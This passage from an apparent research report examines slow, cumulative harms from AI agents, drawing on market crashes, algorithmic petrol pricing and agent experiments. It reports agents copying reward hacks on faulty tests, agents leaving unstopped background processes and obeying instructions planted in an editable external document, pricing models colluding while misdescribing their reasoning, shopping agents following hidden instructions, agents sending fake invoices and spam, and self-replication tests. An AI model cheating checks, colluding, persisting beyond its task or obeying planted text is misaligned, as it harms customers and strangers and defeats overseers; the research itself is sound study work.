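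That program's role in the crash is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, replied that the firm's orders made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while they were executing. The second figure shows that the program kept to its limit, but a program can still do damage within a bad limit. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

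At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard in the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The pause came exactly at the contract's low for the day, according to a journal paper by the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). Buyers then returned and the price stabilised. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without it.

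The United States had had market-wide trading halts since 1988, but the crash did not trigger them. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and by Schapiro's figures, the index was about 9.2% below the previous day's close after the five-minute plunge. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that regulators later lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% and based them on the S&P 500 instead.

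They also introduced halts for individual shares. Since April 2013, a system called limit up-limit down has prevented trades outside a price band and paused trading when buyers and sellers need time to settle on a new price. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system permanent. It cites an analysis by the regulator's economists in which the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings compared with the simpler halts they replaced, though the result depended on the method used. After turbulent trading on 24 August 2015, the exchanges changed how shares reopen after a pause, to avoid repeated pauses.

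These halts rely on an exchange that can see every trade and on a price movement that everyone agrees is too large. A household overpaying £4 a month for insurance would never trigger one.

### Petrol prices in Germany

The older case most like that overcharging comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. This software does more than apply a fixed formula. Its developers advertise systems that learn from past prices, sales and competitors' behaviour, according to Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's authors.

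No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

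Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy software and raise margins for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each of its stations would. The idea is that headquarters may help pay for the software, and that its decision has little to do with conditions at any one station. On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but the effect depended on the local market:

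| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopts |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely become better at predicting demand, stations without local rivals should have gained too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little from undercutting a neighbour that matches the cut moments later.

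Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), an earlier draft of the paper, found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Someone checking after six months would have seen no increase. The delay is consistent with software gradually learning not to compete, though the draft also mentions a theoretical alternative, in which algorithms charge too much because they make correlated mistakes.

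The difference was small for a driver. In the same draft, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. The study does not identify anything that ended the higher margins, and its data stop in December 2018. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between companies, and that in most countries a company does not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own.

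In 2013, Germany began requiring petrol stations to report every price change so that drivers could find cheap petrol. The pricing software used the same data to track rivals' prices. The economists later used this data as their evidence, but most industries publish nothing comparable.

The study's biggest weakness is that it infers adoption from stations' habits. The 2021 draft used three habits instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. The estimated average increase rose from 9% in the drafts to about 15% in the final version. Where there were two stations and both adopted, the estimate rose from 28% in Assad's 2020 working paper to 38% a year later. Every version shows an average increase and no increase at stations without rivals. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) rated an early version a "weak positive".

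The economists also cannot tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, the higher margins might come from sharing a supplier, and more varied software could help. Variety might not help if separate programs each learned to avoid competing. If a brand made other changes to its pricing when it introduced the software, the method could attribute the effects of those changes to the software too.

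*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), by contrast, found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion in an experiment where people chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. But developers of petrol-pricing software say that a large majority of their customers let it run without intervening. According to the paper, its result may also be a lower bound, since companies would adopt the algorithms more readily if they expected them to be profitable.

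### Why repeated small effects are hard to attribute

The economists who studied petrol prices could measure the harm in cents and compare similar stations. Harms from social media are harder to study, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses research on social media as a guide to harms that might build up through repeated use of AI, and gives three reasons why such harms would be hard to see. This position paper is mainly about chatbots and does not claim that repeated use of AI has been proved harmful.

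The first reason is that slow harms are harder to notice. A gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record that can be copied and shown to someone, as a dangerous answer from a chatbot does. Each post in a social media feed may be acceptable even when the feed as a whole shows a person only a narrow range of views.

It is hard to tell whether an assistant caused a harm because people choose what they use. If someone becomes more isolated while relying on an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more did fare worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the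 trial cannot establish that the extra use was the cause.

Influence can also run in both directions. One study of social media found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. A researcher who treats each post as an independent choice would miss this, and could make the same mistake when studying an agent that adjusts to its user's approval while the user adjusts to the agent.

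The third difficulty is measurement. Researchers must choose an outcome, a time period and a baseline, and averages can hide harm to some users. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. In a hypothetical case, if one user in ten loses nine points on a well-being scale and the other nine gain one point each, the average change is zero. Testing subgroups could reveal the harm, but a researcher who tests 20 of them at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive even if none is affected.

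### How far the analogies reach

Worms are an imperfect guide to agents because their creators built them to spread and to resist removal. Most agents do neither, and many stop when a bill goes unpaid, whereas Conficker ran on computers and electricity that its victims paid for. The speed at which worms spread is therefore weak evidence of how many orphaned agents there will be. Conficker's slow clean-up is more relevant. By the time infections were declining, its creators had long since lost control, and most copies kept running because the owners of the infected computers didn't know or didn't care. An agent might be orphaned under the same conditions, especially if it runs an open-weight model, whose files are public, on a computer that its owner rarely checks.

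The book and the flash crash show that sensible rules can produce bad results when they interact, but the rules were crude. Eisen could work out both sellers' formulas from a few days of prices. An agent built on a language model might recognise that no textbook is worth a million dollars and stop, or at least ask its operator. It might also vary its behaviour enough to make a milder spiral much harder to reconstruct.

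Petrol-pricing software is a closer match, since it apparently learned from experience and many of its users let it run without intervening. But it performs a single task with a single measurable goal, whereas a general-purpose agent may behave differently from one shop or owner to the next. That variation could disrupt the kind of coordination seen in Germany, unless the agents share a model that tends towards the same strategy. Researchers have since tested this possibility by letting language models set prices in simulated markets.

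Somebody happened to find each of these cases, so they probably undercount slow harms, as reported incidents do. Eisen thought his laboratory could not have stumbled on the only price spiral of its kind, and it noticed that one because the price had reached seven figures. The petrol study needed a national database of prices to find its case.

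## Experiments with groups of AI agents

In an experiment, researchers can build a group of agents, record every message and change one condition at a time, whereas those who study software already in use have to wait for a harm to happen and then find it. Most experiments with groups of agents date from 2025 or 2026. Few were designed to study slow harm, but several are relevant to how it might start, spread or last.

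### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, but agents could also spread a fault by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the second possibility in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

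Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told to stop and explain if they could not do the task, and were forbidden to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at a particular test. An agent cheated if it broke this ban, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

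Vaid preregistered the experiments. A protocol written before each one set the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Preregistration prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that gave the desired result.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was empty. A later experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that had an empty file and didn't read the sentence cheated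 in 4 of 68.

Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from the teams themselves. A problem that makes cheating easy will produce more cheats to copy, and also more agents that would have cheated anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheats. The share of agents that cheated still rose steeply:

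| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat get accepted. But Vaid mentions another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how developers rank may depend on the experiment's set-up.

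Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When the file included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that an acceptance may act as permission and that the code itself shows a method that works. Rejection withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the method. A check that catches almost every individual cheat could therefore still leave a large total amount of cheating if other agents can read the rejected work. Vaid did not test whether deleting that work would help.

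Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked much better when the file did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 82% after the same warning when the file marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents wrote honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% after the same period when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, even though their networks also contained a planted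 cheater. Whether cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

The habit also faded when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Restarting an agent might therefore remove most of the habit, as long as the new session does not read the same shared file.

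About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating. Many real tasks have a faulty check somewhere, but few leave agents with only cheating or certain failure, so the percentages don't predict well how agents would behave in ordinary work. The comparisons between conditions are more informative because agents in both conditions faced the same impossible test.

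### Tasks that outlast the conversation

Vaid's agents worked for a few rounds in private copies of a task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents in conditions closer to everyday use. In February 2026 they ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine that ran around the clock, with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents could use email and a shared chat server, and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

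Several failures continued after the conversations that caused them had ended. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep updating a file and to watch it for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

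Another researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations. Without telling its owner, each agent started a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent emails with large attachments, and after ten, the owner's email server stopped working.

The most durable failure involved a document stored outside the agent's machine. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher could then give Ash new instructions by editing the document. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the text after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server, tried to talk another agent into shutting down and, without being asked, sent the link to a third agent. Ending the original conversation would not have stopped any of this, because the instructions were in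 a file that neither Ash nor its owner controlled.

Useful lessons sometimes lasted less well. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked manipulative. The second agent said it would refuse them in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files.

The longest-running example in the original version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) was an exchange between two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other's messages. That version reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days. The later version reports that it lasted about one hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. Both versions report that one of the agents had also set up a job to check for the other's messages indefinitely.

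Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that could happen and did not try to estimate how common they are. They also gave outsiders direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. The agents rarely scheduled their own work and usually asked for instructions, so most of the lasting processes began with a person's request. Because the researchers were watching, the study cannot show how long a forgotten program would have kept running.

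Fortune (2026) describes longer simulations, in which societies of agents ran for up to 15 days. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Agents using GPT-5-mini committed only two, but their society lasted just seven days because they neglected their own survival. The crimes were simulated and hurt nobody, so the counts mean little in themselves, but the large difference between models suggests that results from one model may not hold for others.

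### Prices and shopping

Markets are the best place to look for small losses that add up, because researchers can work out what each customer should have paid. Pricing software took about a year to raise margins at German petrol stations, but language models might do so faster. Older pricing algorithms often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). A language model can start from written instructions and work in many markets.

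In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. They also checked whether each model's written reasoning accurately described its aims and how it set prices. The model that colluded most was open about wanting to cooperate but gave a misleading account of how it set its prices. The model with the most accurate account still priced above the competitive level in both two-seller and three-seller markets. Reading the models' reasoning was therefore not a reliable way to identify the ones that overcharged.

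Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising in different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market this way without communicating directly. It also cites work on a kind of collusion in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Customers lose money even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

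*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that such studies usually place identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real companies use different models and instructions, have different information, and update their systems at different times, which might break up collusion. But if most agents run on a few models, as Hammond and colleagues expect, nearly identical sellers may be fairly realistic.

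Microsoft researchers studied the customer's side. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for a restaurant meal or a contractor among 300 businesses. Their agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's gain from a purchase as

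*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid and *V* is what the customer's request is worth to them, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. An agent that bought the wrong meal therefore lost its customer the whole price.

The agents were often useful. When the researchers gave them the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. The commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu when agents had to search for themselves.

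When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

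A preference for the first offer could easily cause diffuse harm, because the losses all go in the same direction. Suppose three restaurants quote prices for the same meal, each equally likely to be anywhere between £8 and £12. An agent that always takes the first offer pays £10 on average, while one that takes the cheapest of the three pays £9. The customer sees a reasonable bill and never learns about the other two quotes. Over time, businesses might also spend money on replying faster instead of improving the food or lowering prices.

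The simulation did not test that last step, because neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier purchases. It also had no human shoppers. People often accept the first offer that seems good enough, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would lose more by using an agent than by shopping for themselves.

### Can an agent pay for itself?

Many orphaned agents will stop when the money runs out. An agent that earned its own living would not, so researchers have tried to find out whether any can. The framework in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition as

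E[*R*] ≥ *C*

where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and *C* is what it costs to run. The costs include the model, other tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts.

In recent tests with real money, none of the agents earned enough to pay for themselves. In the longest, one person gave an agent a server and about $21.50 in digital currency and told it to cover its own costs. After a month it had earned $1.11, according to the person's funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support projects. That was less than half a percent of the roughly $300 the server cost for the month. Poor work does not seem to have been the main reason. The agent made 50 submissions to paid competitions, and the organisers rejected none of them and placed it first twice, but it never sold anything. One payment network for agents had 15,155 listings in an August 2026 count,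 and the median listing earned two cents a month. The person who ran the test acknowledges that one agent and one operator are too few to settle whether agents can support themselves.

Companies have tried stronger models for shorter periods. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a small phone app for 24 hours. The agent brought in no new revenue, and the app's users rose from 61 to 66. The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

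Andon Labs, the start-up that put agents in charge of shops, published a larger test on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses for 77 hours with no human help. All 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Three days is a harsh test, since few human founders make a profit in their first week.

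The seven-model test is the most relevant to diffuse harm because its agents burdened strangers. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it, then sent invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, but an agent with a less attentive operator could have kept sending them, and a few recipients might have paid without checking. Andon Labs' rules banned unsolicited messages, so its test could not reveal this behaviour.

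Besides earning money, an agent would need other abilities to stay in operation. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested five models on some of these in 2025. The models could rent computing power and complete many of the separate steps in copying themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would keep running reliably. These results are old, and by April 2026 TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks the scores, had not been updated for 13 months and still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best model.

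Newer evidence shows progress on some of these steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can now carry out the whole copying stage against simple targets, and that the leading commercial models succeed more often. Identity checks were still an obstacle in February, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discussed two studies of replication and judged that neither had shown replication continuing without human help against a realistic series of obstacles. As the UK AISI says of its own tests, success at each step would not prove that an agent could manage the whole sequence.

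The business tests suggest that self-funding agents are unlikely to be common soon. But an agent does not need to earn money if somebody else pays its costs, as Conficker's victims did for the worm, and the tests provide little evidence about such agents.

It is also unclear whether agents would try to keep themselves running. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), groups of agents that needed energy to operate began to produce and trade without any instructions about economics. The GPT-5-mini agents in the simulated society, however, did not keep themselves running.

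### What carries over to society

The incentives in these experiments were unusually strong or unusually simple. Bottleneck Labs told its agents only to make money, whereas most employers also expect staff to protect the company's reputation and obey the law. Such a bare instruction makes bad behaviour more likely, but some operators will write instructions just as careless. The experiments are better evidence of how agents would behave for those operators than of how they would behave in a typical deployment.

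Most of the experiments were too short to show slow harm. A price that rose 0.1% a day, as in the slower textbook spiral, would be only 0.3% higher after 77 hours, and a researcher would probably dismiss that as noise. The longest test with real money lasted a month and involved one agent. Finding no harm in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence of safety, although finding harm within hours, as Vaid did, is still informative.

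The agents also had few people to harm. Vaid's experiments had none, the Microsoft customers were invented, and most of the people who dealt with Ash had volunteered to provoke it. The strangers who received Bottleneck Labs' emails were an exception. One of them complained in public, which suggests that people will notice spam from an agent, though they may be less likely to notice an agent's poor choice of restaurant.

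All the models in the Microsoft study now have more capable successors, which may behave better. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt by businesses to manipulate it, while GPT-4o often sent all its payments to a business that had hidden instructions in its description. But in some conditions both models accepted the first offer every time. In Vaid's experiments, the older GPT-4.1 cheated less than GPT-5.6 Luna when neither had seen any cheating. More capable models will not necessarily be free of a bias, especially one that customers do not notice.

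### How to test slow harm directly

A direct test would follow real people for at least a year. Researchers could recruit households that want help with insurance and other bills, and randomly assign them to three groups. Households in the first group would all use the same agent, those in the second would use agents built on different models, and those in the third would use no agent. Comparing what each group paid for similar cover would show whether agents cause losses that individual households could not see, and whether sharing a model makes those losses add up. The researchers would also have to count the time that agents save, and refund any losses they found.

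Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose an agent costs a household £4 a month, and monthly spending varies between similar households with a standard deviation of about £40. By a standard formula, the researchers would need about 1,600 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agents could affect the prices that other people pay, the researchers should assign whole towns instead of single households, because neighbours in different groups would influence each other's results. The number of towns would then matter more than the number of households. Vaid's 12 networks were similarly too few to show whether cheating spread further in some network shapes than in others.

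Some of the households could also help measure how long agents persist. At the end of the year, people who had agreed beforehand would leave their agents running but stop checking on them. The researchers would cap each agent's spending, keep a way to halt it, and record every month which agents were still running, which could still use a bank card, and who was paying for them.

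## Counts and surveys of deployed agents

Nobody keeps a count of the AI agents in ordinary use, so the available figures come from market researchers, website owners, AI developers and surveys of companies. These sources count different things, and many of the organisations behind them sell AI or protection against it.

### How many agents are running

IDC, a market research company, estimated that 28.6 million agents were active worldwide in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion by 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. Two months later, TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gave the same global totals, citing a Chinese report on computing power, and put China's share at 4.95 million. The matching totals probably come from a single estimate. TechNode does not explain the counting method.

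IDC's report also promotes "daily active agents", a measure proposed by the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu. It is meant to count the agents that complete tasks and create value each day, so it would presumably exclude an orphaned agent that does nothing useful.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run at once. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with a cheaper one. These are estimates of capacity, and the hardware may not all be used for agents.

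Li and Bye define an agent as one session that never stops running. An agent that works for one minute a day needs only 1/1,440 as much computing capacity, so there could be far more orphaned agents than a capacity estimate suggests, provided that each does very little.

### Registrations on Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum reserved for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and the forum's claimed total soon reached 1.5 million. Some agents appeared to found a religion or declare humanity obsolete, and the story spread worldwide.

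*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per account. Anyone could register more agents with a simple automated loop. People could also post under any agent's name, so some of the posts may not have come from agents.

Li then tried to separate agents that were following their own schedule from agents that people were prompting. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the software used in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post at once disturbs the rhythm. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

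CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

Perfectly even posting gives a value of zero. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 1,510 (15.3%) were clearly autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The forum claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

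A 44-hour outage provided a check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, well above their usual share, as one would expect if people were actively using those agents.

The 15.3% figure may still be too low. An OpenClaw agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it posts at random with probability *p*, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only when *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posted half the times it woke, with no human intervention, would have a coefficient of about 0.71 and fall in the middle group. The method can also err in the other direction, because an owner may have written detailed instructions for an agent that posts at regular intervals.

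The reset also gives a rare independent glimpse of how long neglected agents last. About three quarters of the agents Li had originally classed as autonomous did not reappear during the study. Some owners probably never noticed that their agents had lost access. This supports the idea that many neglected agents stop when a login expires. But an agent that disappeared from Moltbook could still have been running on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's email.

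### Agents in web traffic

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had generated more web traffic than people for the first time. *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) attributed 57.4% of traffic to agents and 42.6% to humans, but Cloudflare's chart counts bots of every kind, and Prince called the data "a bit messy". By another count, cited in *FP-Agent* (2026), bots already made up 51% of web traffic in 2024.

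*FP-Agent* divides AI bots into four groups: crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for AI search, crawlers that fetch pages for a chatbot's answer, and agents that operate a browser to carry out a task. Only agents, which are a minority of bots, can fill in a form or buy something.

*The Agentic Web Index* suggests that browser-operating agents account for little of the traffic on ordinary websites. It covers more than 5,000 sites monitored by Known Agents, a company that sells bot-tracking tools. Bots account for 35% of visits to these sites, and 28% of bot traffic is related to AI, so AI bots make about one visit in ten. The types of bot listed in the index make up 99.9% of bot traffic, and browser-operating agents are not among them.

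Either these agents are rare on such sites or the company cannot recognise them. The second explanation is plausible, because Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable details a website could use to identify them, and that 6 imitated an ordinary Chrome browser.

For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), university researchers left test websites open from January to May 2026 and recorded the uninvited visitors. These included search crawlers, scrapers and security scanners, but none clearly matched any of the web agents the researchers had studied. This is weak evidence that agents are rare, since few people would have a reason to send an agent to an obscure test site.

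DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reports that AI agent traffic rose by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. That increase matters more than the growth in total traffic, because an agent that gets past a login page can spend money or change records. But the number of these requests could still be small if it started very low.

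Even a perfect traffic count would measure requests instead of agents. Wheatley notes that a chatbot may search hundreds of websites to answer one question. An orphaned agent that checks one page every morning makes only 365 visits a year, too few to show up on any traffic chart.

### How long agents work unsupervised

Developers can see more than websites can, at least for their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each turn lasts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

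The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

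The company also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so at least 27% probably had no human involved. The share with a person involved was 67% on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

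Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. This is more reassuring about acute harm than about slow harm, because people reverse a mistake only if they notice it.

None of these figures shows how long an agent stays in use. An agent that checked a website for 30 seconds every morning for three years would appear in data on turns as about 1,100 very short pieces of work, indistinguishable from 1,100 people each asking one quick question. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it cannot reconstruct what their agents do over time.

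Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The study leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is exchanging messages with the agent, so it would miss most forgotten agents. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as "a substantial share of activity".

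### What developers disclose about stopping and safety

The AI Agent Index describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all the agents or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who suspects a fault in one billing agent may hesitate to do that.

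Developers disclosed even less about testing and transparency:

| Missing from public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Any information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Usage monitoring, beyond a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| Any guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |

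The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. This is a concern because business agents are among the most likely to keep running after people lose interest in them. At least six of the business platforms let an agent start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved while it runs.

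An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. A developer may have a stop button without describing it publicly, or may test its agent and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The entries are also almost a year old, and the products may have changed since.

Nearly all of the agents in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, as Hammond and colleagues would expect. This supports one assumption behind the theory of correlated errors. However, the sample favours prominent products, and nine of the agents let customers choose between model providers. The index also does not show how many people use each product, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of agent activity that depends on any one model.

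### What companies find on their own systems

Surveys can cover agents inside companies that website owners, and often developers, cannot see. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. In that figure, a company with one small trial counts the same as a company with a thousand agents.

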